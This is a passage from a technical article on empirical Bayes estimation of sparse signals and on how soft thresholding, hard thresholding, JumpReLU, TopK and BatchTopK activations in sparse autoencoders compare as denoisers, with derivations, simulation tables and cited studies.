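Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. It can work because two averages of the readings are enough to find ε and s. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, the mean square of the readings is 1 + εs² and the mean fourth power is 3 + 6εs² + 3εs⁴. With ε = 0.1 and s = 4, these are 2.6 and 89.4. Solving the two equations gives ε and s, although no single reading shows whether its signal was active.

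A few large readings dominate a mean fourth power, so maximum likelihood is a better way to estimate the activity rate. Johnstone and Silverman choose the rate ε that maximises the sum of log((1 − ε)φ(yᵢ) + εg(yᵢ)) over the readings. The slope of this sum falls steadily as ε rises, so a simple search finds the maximum. If nearly all the signals are zero, the estimated rate is small and the rule removes most readings. If many are active, the rate is large and the rule leaves most readings nearly unchanged. The method can also estimate the slab's scale.

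They tested how well the estimated rate follows the true one on signals with 10,000 entries, of which between 5 and all 10,000 were non-zero, with values uniformly distributed between −5 and 5. They turned each estimated rate into a threshold and compared it with the threshold that had the smallest error on the same data. The two thresholds were close across the whole range of non-zero counts, and so were their errors. The fitted slab was a Laplace distribution, although the non-zero values came from a uniform one, so the method tolerated a considerable mismatch in the slab.

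Estimating the prior's shape from the data as well can reduce the error further. *The Horseshoe Estimator* (van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2014) discusses a test with 1,000 signals, of which 10 equal 10, 90 share a value between 2 and 7, and the rest are zero. An empirical Bayes method by Koenker and Mizera, which does not fix the slab's form in advance, had a much lower error at every setting than the horseshoe estimator, the posterior mean under Carvalho, Polson and Scott's horseshoe prior. The true prior in this test has only three values, which a flexible method can learn but a smooth slab cannot represent.

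### Exact zeros from the posterior median

The median of x given y does produce exact zeros. For a positive reading, it is zero as long as the probability that x is positive is at most one half. In the example with ε = 0.1 and s = 4, this holds up to a reading of about 2.77, almost exactly where the activity probability reaches one half. The median is 0 at readings of 1 and 2, then 2.11 at 3, 3.74 at 4 and 4.71 at 5. It is continuous but rises very steeply just above the threshold, and for readings well above the threshold it almost coincides with the posterior mean.

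Johnstone and Silverman recommend the posterior median and compared it with the posterior mean in simulations. They set 5, 50 or 500 of 1,000 signals to a fixed value of 3, 4, 5 or 7 and fitted a Laplace slab to the readings. With 50 non-zero signals, the total squared errors were as follows.

| Value of the non-zero signals | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 201 | 169 | 122 | 85 |
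| Posterior median | 214 | 156 | 101 | 73 |

The mean performed best only at the smallest value. Over all twelve settings, the median's error averaged 17% above that of the best method in the comparison, and the mean's averaged 27% above it. This does not contradict the proof, because the signals all had the same size. No Laplace distribution produces such signals, so neither rule was optimal and the mean had no guaranteed advantage.

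The posterior median is also safer when small errors matter. Suppose a million signals are all zero and the prior has an activity rate of 0.001. The posterior mean gives a non-zero estimate for every signal, typically around 0.001 in size. The squares of these errors sum to something on the order of 1, which is negligible, but the square roots of their absolute values sum to about 30,000, far more than with a good thresholding rule. Castillo and van der Vaart (2012) use this argument in *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* to show that the posterior mean generally misses the best possible error rate when errors are raised to a power below 1 before being summed. The median avoids this problem because it sets nearly all of these estimates to zero.

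### A true value far outside the prior

The weakness of the posterior mean is its dependence on the assumed slab. Suppose someone uses the Bernoulli–Gaussian formula with s = 4 and one signal has a true value far beyond the assumed range. Its activity is beyond doubt, so the estimate is c·y. The bias is −(1 − c)x, and the risk is approximately

(x/17)² + c².

| True value x | 8 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
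| Posterior mean, Gaussian slab with s = 4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 35.5 |
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.14 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The posterior mean has lower risk than soft thresholding up to about x = 20. Beyond that its risk grows without bound, while that of soft thresholding stays at 2.30. This hardly matters if the Gaussian slab is right, since only about one active signal in 1.7 million exceeds 20 in size, but it can matter a great deal if the true distribution has heavier tails.

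Estimating s from the data reduces the problem, because very large readings raise the estimate, but one value of s still has to fit both moderate and extreme signals. Castillo and van der Vaart point out that letting the slab's variance grow with the number of readings only moves the problem to larger signals.

### Heavy-tailed slabs

Tweedie's formula also applies to the active signals alone, and it shows why a Gaussian slab causes the trouble. Given that the signal is active, the average of x is y plus the slope of log g(y). For a Gaussian slab this slope is −y/(1 + s²), so the shrinkage grows in proportion to y. For a Laplace slab the slope, and so the shrinkage, levels off at a constant. For a Cauchy slab, whose density falls only as 1/x², the slope is close to −2/y when y is large, so the shrinkage goes to zero.

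| Shrinkage of an active reading | y = 5 | y = 10 | y = 20 | y = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian slab, s = 4 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| Laplace slab, standard deviation 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Standard Cauchy slab | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Far from zero, the posterior mean with a Laplace slab behaves like a soft threshold with a small offset. With a Cauchy slab, it leaves large readings nearly unchanged. Of the three slabs, the Gaussian shrinks a reading of 5 the least and readings of 20 or more the most.

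Theorems about worst-case error depend on the same distinction. Johnstone and Silverman assume that the log density of the slab has a bounded slope, which rules out a Gaussian slab. Under this and some milder conditions, they prove that their empirical Bayes rules have a bounded average squared error on every signal. They also prove that, when few signals are active, the error is within a constant factor of the best that any rule could guarantee, plus a term of order (log n)³/n for n readings. Both results hold for the posterior mean and the posterior median, and neither rule needs the true activity rate.

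Castillo and van der Vaart give a matching negative result for Gaussian slabs fixed in advance. They consider a vector of n signals, p of them non-zero. If the sum of the squared signals is much larger than p·log(n/p), the posterior distribution ends up at a distance from the true vector proportional to that vector's length. If the sum is no larger than that, the Gaussian slab does no harm, but estimating every signal as zero gives the same order of error. They conclude that "Gaussian priors really are problematic". Slabs with tails at least as heavy as the Laplace distribution's reach the best possible rate when combined with a suitable prior on the number of non-zero signals.

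These theorems give worst-case error rates over all signals, up to unspecified constants, as n grows and the active fraction shrinks. They do not show that a heavy-tailed slab has a smaller average error at ε = 0.1, and the proof above shows that it cannot if the signal is Bernoulli–Gaussian. A heavy-tailed slab is slightly less accurate on that signal but protects against large values, much as the minimax threshold does.

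Other priors also give this protection. The horseshoe prior has no point mass at zero, but its density rises to infinity there and its tails are like the Cauchy distribution's. Van der Pas and colleagues prove that its posterior mean has at most twice the minimax error in the very sparse limit, when the number of non-zero signals is known. Martin and Walker (2018), in *Asymptotically minimax empirical Bayes estimation of a sparse normal mean vector*, keep the Gaussian slab but centre it on the reading instead of on zero. The estimate is then the activity probability times y, without the factor c, and it reaches the minimax rate. Because the data now enter the calculation twice, they raise the likelihood to a power slightly below 1 to stop the estimates from following the readings too closely.

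How heavy the slab's tails should be depends on what the user wants from the posterior distribution. In *Empirical Bayes analysis of spike and slab posterior distributions*, Castillo and Mismer (2018) studied Johnstone and Silverman's method with ten non-zero signals of size 5.3 among ten million. With a standard Laplace slab, the posterior mean had a total squared error of about 158 and the median 167. The average squared distance between the truth and a random draw from the posterior was 1,110, which is the squared error of the mean plus the posterior variance. The variance was therefore about 950, six times the squared error it should indicate, so error bars from this posterior would be far too wide.

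A slab with Cauchy tails raised the errors of the mean and the median to about 191 and 192, but lowered the average distance for a random draw to 287. Castillo and Mismer prove that the Laplace slab's excess grows without limit as the signal gets sparser, and that a Cauchy slab avoids this. They trace the problem to a slightly high estimate of the activity rate, and suggest adding a penalty that favours smaller rates. A denoiser needs only the point estimate, and for that the Laplace slab did slightly better in this test.

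## The case for hard gates: hard threshold, JumpReLU and TopK

Hard gates set some estimates to exactly zero and leave the remaining observed values unchanged. Soft thresholding also produces exact zeros, but it shrinks every other estimate, and the posterior mean never produces an exact zero. The penalty behind hard gates depends on the number of non-zero values, regardless of their size.

### From the L0 penalty to the hard threshold

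The L0 penalty adds a fixed cost λ for a non-zero estimate, however large or small. For a single reading y, the task is to find the x that minimises

½(y − x)² + λ · (1 if x ≠ 0, otherwise 0).

The objective is y²/2 at x = 0. At any other x it is at least λ, with equality at x = y. The minimiser is therefore y when y²/2 exceeds λ and zero otherwise, which is a hard threshold at θ = √(2λ). With λ = 2, θ is 2. A reading of 1.9 has y²/2 ≈ 1.81, which is below λ, so the estimate is 0. A reading of 2.1 has y²/2 ≈ 2.21, which is above λ, so the estimate is 2.1.

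Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the three common activation functions of sparse autoencoders. Given the vector u of pre-activations, they seek the non-negative code z that minimises ½‖u − z‖² plus a penalty.

| Penalty on the non-negative code z | Exact minimiser |
|---|---|
| L1: λ times the sum of the values | ReLU with offset λ (one-sided soft threshold) |
| L0: λ times the number of non-zero values | JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ) |
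| L0 budget: at most k non-zero values | TopK, with any negative values set to zero |

TopK follows from the same comparison. Copying a positive entry uᵢ into the code lowers the loss by uᵢ²/2, so the best code with at most k nonzero entries keeps the k largest. If entries of the code can also be negative, the best code keeps the k entries largest in absolute value, a rule that Zhu and colleagues call AbsTopK. They left a two-sided JumpReLU for later work. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) has since introduced one, BiJumpReLU, which is the original two-sided hard threshold.

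Zhu and colleagues use the correspondence to explain why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU, since L0 measures sparsity directly and L1 only approximates it. But the result only identifies the objective each function minimises. That objective measures distance from the noisy reading, not from the clean value, so the result cannot show which function denoises better.

### Why one encoder step is not full sparse coding

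Full sparse coding minimises ½‖a − Dz‖² plus the penalty over codes z, where a is the activation vector and the columns of D are the feature directions. Proximal gradient descent, a standard method, repeatedly moves z in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error and then applies the activation function. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step applies the activation function to the scalar products of a with the feature directions. An SAE encoder performs only this first step, with learned weights in place of D.

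One round is enough if the directions are orthonormal. Otherwise, later rounds subtract the contributions of other active features from each reading. In the earlier example of two directions with a scalar product of 0.3, the readings are 5 and 1.5 although feature 2 is off, and a hard threshold of 1 keeps both. A second round gives 4.55 and 0, and a third gives the true values, 5 and 0, which further rounds leave unchanged. Learned encoder weights can reduce such errors, but Zhu and colleagues describe a single step as an approximate solution and note that extra rounds would make the encoder deeper and require more computation.

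### The best hard threshold for squared error

The L0 penalty leaves λ open. To choose θ for denoising, compare the two options at a given reading y. Returning zero has an average squared error equal to the average of x², and returning y has the average of (x − y)². The first minus the second is

2y·m(y) − y².

Keeping a positive reading is therefore better whenever m(y) is more than y/2, and the best threshold satisfies

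m(θ) = θ/2.

At y = θ, a hard threshold can return only 0 or θ, and the better choice is the one closer to the posterior mean m(θ). The optimal threshold is where the two are equally close, so m(θ) = θ/2. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, m(y) = c·w(y)·y, where c = s²/(1 + s²) and w(y) is the posterior probability that the signal is active, so the condition becomes w(θ) = 1/(2c). This probability is slightly above one half because a kept reading still contains noise. With ε = 0.1 and s = 4, it is 17/32, or about 0.53, which gives θ of about 2.82 and an equivalent L0 penalty λ = θ²/2 of about 3.97.

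Solving for θ in general gives

θ² = (2/c) · log[((1 − ε)/ε) · √(1 + s²) / (2c − 1)].

| Best hard threshold | s = 1.1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 4.25 | 2.96 | 2.82 | 2.96 |
| ε = 0.01 | 5.18 | 3.84 | 3.61 | 3.69 |

The threshold hardly depends on s when signals are strong, but it rises steeply as s falls toward 1. When s is 1 or less, c is at most one half, so m(y) never reaches y/2, and no finite hard threshold does better than always outputting zero.

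### The risk at one true value

The risk of a hard threshold is low at x = 0, peaks when x is near θ, and falls to about 1 for large x. The table compares a hard threshold at θ = 2.82 with the minimax soft threshold for the same activity rate.

| Risk at true value x | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, θ = 2.82 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 3.62 | 4.36 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
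| Soft threshold, τ = 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.77 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At x = 8, nearly every reading exceeds the threshold, so the only error left is noise. The mean squared error peaks at about 4.49, at x ≈ 2.7, where noise pushes the reading below the threshold about half the time. Each of those readings gives a squared error of x², more than 7.

DasGupta and Johnstone (2014), in *Asymptotic Risk and Bayes Risk of Thresholding and Superefficient Estimates*, analyse the shape of this risk curve for general thresholds. They show that the risk rises above that of the unchanged reading at one noise standard deviation from zero and peaks slightly below the threshold. At θ = 2.82 the crossing is at about 0.93, so the hard threshold is worse than leaving the reading unchanged for true values from about 1 to well beyond 5. Averkamp and Houdré note that soft thresholding has less variance and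 more bias than hard thresholding.

### How JumpReLU learns its threshold

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Each feature has its own threshold θ, and the training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active features. The squared error has no factor of ½, so a given λ gives a lower threshold than in the derivation above.

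On any single input, a tiny change in θ leaves each pre-activation on the same side of the threshold, so the loss does not change and its slope with respect to θ is zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 language models, gives this as the reason that gradient descent cannot train θ directly.

The average loss over all inputs does have a slope. Raising θ by a small amount δ switches the feature off on a share p(θ)δ of inputs, where p is the density of its pre-activations. Each switch saves λ and changes the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the result, which for a direction of length 1 is

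slope = p(θ) · (average of 2θr − θ² when the pre-activation equals θ, minus λ).

Here r is the part of the activation vector, measured along the feature's direction, that the other active features leave unexplained.

In the scalar model, r is the clean value x and its average is m(θ). The slope is then zero when

m(θ) = θ/2 + λ/(2θ).

With λ = 0, this is the condition for the best hard threshold. With a positive λ, the threshold is the value at which keeping a feature reduces the average squared error by exactly λ. For ε = 0.1 and s = 4, λ = 1 raises the threshold from 2.82 to about 2.91, and λ = 4 raises it to about 3.16.

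The formula also shows how gradient descent finds this point. With λ = 0 and θ = 2, keeping a reading at the threshold increases the average squared error by about 2.9, so the slope is negative and training raises θ. At θ = 4, keeping it reduces the error by about 13.5, so training lowers θ.

Replacing r by x is an idealisation, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation vector without access to the clean values. If the directions are orthonormal and the encoder uses them directly, r equals the pre-activation. The condition then becomes θ = √λ, which is the threshold the L0 penalty gives for a single reading, and θ falls to zero when λ does. Training moves θ towards the denoising threshold only to the extent that interference makes a pre-activation differ from the value needed for reconstruction.

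Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from a batch using only the inputs whose pre-activation lies in a narrow window around θ. This is kernel density estimation, which infers the density at a point from the number of samples nearby. In the code, they use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the zero slope of the jump with an artificial one that is non-zero inside the window. They prove that this gives the same gradient as the kernel estimate.

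The bandwidth, or width of the window, is a compromise between including enough readings for a stable estimate and excluding those too far from θ to help much in estimating the slope there. In the scalar example, a window 0.1 noise units wide around 2.82 contains about six of the 4,096 readings in a batch, so the estimate is noisy. A window 0.01 wide is empty more than half the time. Bandwidths have to be judged relative to the scale of the data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well across layers after they scaled the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data with known features, sets both the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1.0.

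### TopK and BatchTopK as moving thresholds

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI adapted an older design to develop TopK SAEs for language models. The activation function keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each input, so the training loss needs no sparsity penalty. TopK is a hard threshold that varies by input and is set by the k-th largest pre-activation.

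*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes BatchTopK as keeping the kB largest pre-activations across a batch of B inputs, so all inputs in the batch share one threshold and the number of active features can vary between them. During training, whether a feature is active depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces the batch-dependent one, which gives a JumpReLU with the same θ for every feature.

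The difference matters when some inputs have more active features than others. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 features with s = 4, on a sparse input with 50 active features and a dense input with 200. The results assume a two-sided rule that keeps an average of 70 features per input, about as many as the best thresholds keep.

| Rule | Threshold, sparse input | Threshold, dense input | Total squared error |
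|---|---|---|---|
| Best hard threshold for each input | 3.09 | 2.49 | 582 |
| BatchTopK | 2.70 | 2.70 | 607 |
| TopK, k = 70 | 2.04 | 3.86 | 1,013 |

TopK moves the threshold in the wrong direction. When few features are active, a large reading is more likely to be noise, so the threshold should be higher. On the sparse input, TopK instead lowers it until 70 features pass, and about 39 of those are noise. On the dense input, it drops 130 of the 200 active features. BatchTopK comes within about 4% of the best possible total because it keeps about 32 features on the sparse input and 108 on the dense one.

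This example holds the noise constant, which favours BatchTopK. If the noise is interference from other features, four times as many active features should roughly double its standard deviation. The best thresholds would then be 3.09 for the sparse input and 5.20 for the dense one. TopK's thresholds would be 2.04 and 4.79, so they would also rise with density. BatchTopK would use about 3.84 for both inputs, which is too high for the sparse one and too low for the dense one. Which rule adapts better therefore depends on how much of the noise comes from other features.

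Gao and colleagues concede that using exactly k features for every token (a word or piece of a word) is probably suboptimal, and would prefer to limit the average number. *SoftSAE* (2026) also argues against a constant k, because it adds noise on simple inputs and misses structure in complex ones, and instead has the SAE set the number for each input.

Replacing the moving threshold of a trained TopK SAE with a fixed one changes its output. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that this matches the average number of active features but not the number on each token. A shared threshold also doesn't account for differences between features. With s = 4, the best threshold is 2.82 for a feature that is active on 10% of inputs and 3.61 for one that is active on 1%. JumpReLU can learn both because it has a separate threshold for each feature.

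### Detection and magnitude as separate tasks

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a feature whose pre-activation is high when the feature is present, and low but sometimes positive when it is absent. ReLU returns those low positive values as false alarms. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them, but it also reduces every genuine value by the same amount. If false alarms reach 2 and a genuine pre-activation is 8, an offset of −2 removes the false alarms but returns 6 for the genuine value, while a JumpReLU with θ = 2 removes them and returns 8. Gated SAEs, an earlier design, also separate activity from magnitude, computing whether a feature is active in one step and how large its value is in another.

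The separation carries over to training. The L0 penalty has no gradient with respect to the encoder and decoder weights, so these are trained only on reconstruction error, while the thresholds control sparsity. In a TopK SAE, the budget controls sparsity and the weights are likewise trained only on reconstruction error. An L1 penalty, in contrast, affects every weight that influences a feature's size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that an SAE can lower this penalty by scaling its feature values down and its decoder directions up, without changing the reconstruction or which features are active. L1 training therefore needs an extra constraint, usually a fixed length for the decoder directions.

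Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK avoids shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the set of active features on each input in trained SAEs, then adjusted the non-zero values to minimise the reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the adjustment raised the values on average. In TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and were not biased upward or downward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still cites this result as an advantage of TopK.

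The test compares feature values with the ones that best reconstruct the activation vector, since the clean values are unknown, so it does not show that shrinkage is absent in general. The adjustment also closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage does not explain the whole difference.

The argument for separation is a sound criticism of L1, whose constant offset serves no purpose on very large readings. It is a weaker defence of the gate, because deciding whether the signal is active and estimating its size both depend on the same reading. At a reading of θ = 2.82, the evidence for and against an active signal is almost evenly balanced. The posterior mean is 1.41, half the reading, but a gate must return either 0 or 2.82. Either choice adds θ²/4, or about 2, to the minimum average squared error at that reading.

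### Instability near the threshold

The jump also makes estimates unstable. If a signal's true value equals the threshold, θ = 2.82, then half the time the hard threshold keeps one of two independent readings and drops the other, and the two estimates differ by at least 2.82. This happens about 21% of the time when the true value is 4, and about 3% when it is 5.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a similar pattern in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and recorded which features stayed active. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive on the paraphrased text, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the average chance that a rare feature stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary width had little effect.

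Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs to widen the gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, but this made rare features less stable. The chance that a rare feature stayed active fell from 0.585 to 0.428, the reconstruction error rose from 0.880 to 3.584, and the share of features that were ever active fell from 96.7% to 73.2%. A more targeted objective trains each feature that is active on the original text to rank above its closest competitors on the rewritten text. On texts not used to choose the method, it raised the chance that rare features stayed active from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error. It made no clear difference on Gemma-2-9B.

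Rewriting a text may change the signal as well as the noise, since some features may respond to wording. The experiment also counts only whether features are active. Soft thresholding would switch borderline features on and off too, but their values would be close to zero when it did. The specific weakness of a hard gate is the size of the change, from θ to zero.

### The loss of weak signals

A hard threshold that works well for strong signals discards many weaker ones. With ε = 0.1 and s = 4, the best threshold returns zero for about half of all active signals. This adds only modestly to the squared error, because the discarded signals account for only about 10% of the total squared size. The omissions matter more to a researcher who wants a complete list of the features present on an input.

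With weaker slabs, almost no active signals pass the gate: at s = 1.1, the best threshold of 4.25 keeps only about 0.4% of them. Guo and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this for very sparse signals. When the typical active value is small compared with √(log(1/ε)), the best hard threshold has exactly the same worst-case error as always estimating zero.

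## Which rule has the smallest error on a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal

A fair comparison on a signal with known ε and s sets the soft threshold τ and the hard threshold θ to the values that minimize each rule's average error. The posterior mean has nothing to tune, and no rule has a smaller average error.

### The error formulas

The average error of any rule is (1 − ε) times its error on zeros plus ε times its error on active signals. On zeros the reading is pure noise z. Soft thresholding then has the error r(0) = 2[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)]. A hard threshold returns z unchanged whenever |z| > θ, so its error is the average of z² over those cases:

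2[Φ(−θ) + θφ(θ)].

At a threshold of 2.82, the hard rule's error on zeros is 0.047, about 60 times the soft rule's. Both rules produce false alarms equally often, but the soft rule shrinks them to a fraction of their size.

For active signals, both rules need three quantities. An active reading is normal with variance 1 + s², and for a threshold t (τ or θ)

- a = t/√(1 + s²) is the threshold measured in standard deviations of an active reading,
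- p = 2Φ(a) − 1 is the probability that an active reading falls below the threshold,
- q = p − 2aφ(a) is the share of the active readings' mean square that lies below the threshold.

With s = 4 and t = 2.82, p is 0.51 and q is 0.07.

Soft thresholding subtracts from y a correction h(y), which equals y when |y| ≤ τ and ±τ otherwise. Its error is therefore z − h(y), and the average square of that is 1 − 2·(average of z·h(y)) + (average of h(y)²). For normal noise, the average of z·h(y) equals the average slope of h. That slope is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, so its average is p. The average of h(y)² is (1 + s²)q from the readings below the threshold and τ²(1 − p) from those above. The error on active signals is

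1 − 2p + (1 + s²)q + τ²(1 − p).

For the hard rule, recall that an active signal with reading y has mean c·y and variance c, where c = s²/(1 + s²). The variance c contributes to the error whatever the rule returns. Keeping the reading adds (1 − c)²y², and dropping it adds c²y². Averaging over active readings gives

c + (1 − q + s⁴q)/(1 + s²).

The s⁴q term comes from dropped signals and is the largest. With s = 4 and θ = 2.82, the formula gives 0.94 + (0.93 + 18.97)/17 ≈ 2.11.

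The minimum error is the average of the posterior variance v(y), which works out as

εc + εc²∫y²(1 − w(y))N(y; 0, 1 + s²)dy,

where N(y; 0, 1 + s²) is the density of active readings. The term εc is the error of someone who knows which signals are active and returns c·y for each. The integral is the price of not knowing. It grows when active signals produce readings that look like noise, for which w(y) is small. With ε = 0.1 and s = 4, the two terms are 0.094 and 0.112, so more than half of the smallest possible error comes from doubt about which signals are active.

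Lu, Dai and Eldar (2019), in *Optimal Number of Measurements in a Linear System with Quadratically Decreasing SNR*, write the same minimum as εs²(1 − c·I), where I is the average of w(y)·y²/(1 + s²) over active readings. Here εs² is the error of always estimating zero, and c·I is the share of that error that the posterior mean removes. In the example, I is 0.925, so the posterior mean removes 87% of the error, reducing it from 1.6 to 0.207. In practice, they avoid the integral by averaging the slope of m(y) over the actual readings, which estimates the minimum error without access to the signals.

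### The comparison

Evaluating these formulas numerically for ε = 0.1, and searching for the best threshold in each case, gives the following average errors.

| Slab standard deviation s | Posterior mean | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.090 (τ = 2.19) | 0.100 (no finite θ) |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.189 (τ = 1.55) | 0.242 (θ = 2.96) |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.259 (τ = 1.31) | 0.253 (θ = 2.82) |
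| 10 | 0.172 | 0.302 (τ = 1.20) | 0.195 (θ = 3.02) |

Soft thresholding comes closer to the minimum error when the signal is weak, and hard thresholding does when it is strong. At s = 2 the soft rule's error is 5% above the minimum and the hard rule's is 34% above. At s = 10 the soft rule is 75% above and the hard rule 13%. At s = 4 both are about a quarter above. In a batch of 1,000 readings with 900 zeros and 100 active values of standard deviation 4, the expected total squared error is 207 for the posterior mean, 259 for the soft rule and 253 for the hard rule. Leaving the readings unchanged would give an expected error of 1,000.

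The minimum error rises and then falls as signals get stronger, because larger signals add more error when missed but are missed less often.

The soft and hard threshold rules have equal error at s ≈ 3.8 when ε = 0.1, and at s ≈ 2.8 when ε = 0.01. The hard rule becomes the better of the two at a smaller s when the signal is sparser, because the soft rule needs a higher threshold to suppress the extra zeros and also subtracts that threshold from every active reading.

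As s grows without limit, the soft rule's error rises to its worst-case value of 0.329. The hard rule's error falls slowly towards 0.1, the noise in the active readings alone, and is still 0.116 at s = 100.

For very weak signals, neither threshold rule helps much. At s = 0.5, always estimating zero gives an error of 0.0250, and the best soft threshold improves on this only in the sixth decimal place. Multiplying every reading by 0.0244 lowers the error to 0.0244.

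Each threshold in the table is tuned to s. Someone who knows only the activity rate would use the minimax soft threshold, 1.14, which has an error of 0.217 at s = 2, 0.266 at s = 4 and 0.303 at s = 10. Not knowing s therefore raises the soft rule's error by 14% at s = 2, 3% at s = 4 and almost nothing at s = 10. At s = 4 this increase is much smaller than the gap between either threshold rule and the posterior mean, so the shape of the rule affects the error more than fine tuning does.

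### Why both threshold rules miss the minimum

The excess error of any rule f is the average of (f(y) − m(y))². It splits into a part from readings the rule sets to zero and a part from readings it keeps. For ε = 0.1 and s = 4, the split is as follows.

| Part of the average error | Soft, τ = 1.31 | Hard, θ = 2.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 0.2066 | 0.2066 |
| Excess from readings set to zero | 0.0005 | 0.0261 |
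| Excess from the size of kept readings | 0.0520 | 0.0207 |
| Total | 0.2591 | 0.2534 |

The hard rule's gap is about 0.047. Dropping weak signals accounts for 0.026 of it, nearly all from readings between 2 and 2.82. Those readings are more likely to be noise than signal, but the posterior mean still returns a small estimate for them. Leaving kept readings unshrunk accounts for the other 0.021, mostly from readings just past the threshold, where the hard rule returns about 3 but the average true value is below 2.

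The soft rule discards almost no useful signal, but it misjudges the sizes of the readings it keeps. Its estimates are too large on the whole for kept readings below about 2.9, which adds 0.015 to the error, and too small for those above 2.9, which adds 0.037. No single offset can fix both, because raising τ would improve the estimates for the doubtful lower readings but worsen those for the clear higher ones.

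### The best size for a kept reading

Suppose a rule f must return zero for readings y outside a set K but may return any value for those inside it. Its error exceeds that of the posterior mean m(y) by the average, over all readings, of m(y)² where y is outside K and (f(y) − m(y))² where y is inside. The values f returns inside K affect only the second expression, which is zero when f(y) = m(y). For any fixed K, the best rule therefore returns the posterior mean inside K.

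The argument holds however a gate picks K, including for TopK, where K also depends on the other readings. If the signals are independent and the prior is known, the other readings carry no information about x, so the average of x given all the readings is still m(y).

Using posterior-mean magnitudes with the gate at 2.82 lowers the error in the example from 0.253 to 0.233. These magnitudes also make a lower gate worthwhile. With the gate at 2, the error is 0.210, almost the minimum, while an ordinary hard threshold at 2 has an error of 0.378. Hard thresholding needs a higher threshold because it returns every false alarm at full size.

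Lowering the gate makes the estimates less sparse. A gate at 2.82 keeps about 54 readings in 1,000, and a gate at 2 keeps about 104. If the loss is the squared error plus a penalty λ for each non-zero estimate, keeping a reading lowers the expected loss exactly when m(y)² exceeds λ.

Simulations by Johnstone and Silverman compared, on the same data, the posterior median under a fitted Laplace slab with a hard threshold set at the point where that median becomes non-zero. The two rules keep the same readings and differ only in the sizes they return. The median had the smaller total squared error in all twelve settings. With 50 non-zero signals among 1,000, its error was 17% to 22% lower. This is only an approximate test of the posterior mean, which differs slightly from the posterior median.

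### Comparing the rules at equal sparsity

The best soft threshold in the table leaves many more estimates non-zero than the best hard threshold. At s = 4 the soft rule keeps about 246 readings in 1,000, of which 171 are noise, while the hard rule keeps 54, of which 4 are noise. At s = 2 the soft rule keeps 158 and the hard rule keeps 21.

Soft thresholding has a larger error than the hard rule when it is limited to the number of readings the hard rule keeps. At s = 4, a soft threshold of 2.82 keeps the same 54 readings, but its error is 0.518, twice the hard rule's 0.253. At s = 2, soft thresholding has a much smaller error than the hard rule at its best threshold, 1.55, but at 2.96, where it matches the hard rule's count, its error is 0.287 against 0.242. The order reverses when both rules keep more readings, because a hard rule with a threshold of 1.55 would return more than a hundred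 false alarms per 1,000 readings without shrinking them.

The soft rule's advantage on weak signals therefore depends on being able to return many small non-zero values. If the number of non-zero estimates is fixed in advance at a low value, the hard rule is better over a wider range of signal strengths than the comparison of the rules' lowest errors suggests.

### The same reversal in published comparisons

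Johnstone and Silverman's simulations also show the reversal for signals of a single size. Their soft threshold is the τ that minimises SURE (Stein's unbiased risk estimate), which is 1 − 2p + (average of h(y)²), computed from the data. Their hard threshold came from the fitted prior. The table lists the total squared errors of both rules beside the posterior mean's from the earlier comparison, with 50 non-zero signals among 1,000.

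| Value of the non-zero signals | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold (SURE) | 202 | 209 | 210 | 210 |
| Hard threshold (empirical Bayes) | 273 | 189 | 130 | 91 |
| Posterior mean (Laplace slab) | 201 | 169 | 122 | 85 |

The standard error of these figures is about 3. Soft thresholding matches the posterior mean at a signal strength of 3 and has more than twice its error at 7. The soft rule's error barely changes with signal strength and stays close to its worst-case bound of 204 for this activity rate. With 500 non-zero signals, the hard rule's error drops below the soft rule's only at a strength between 5 and 7, consistent with the crossover occurring at higher strengths for denser signals.

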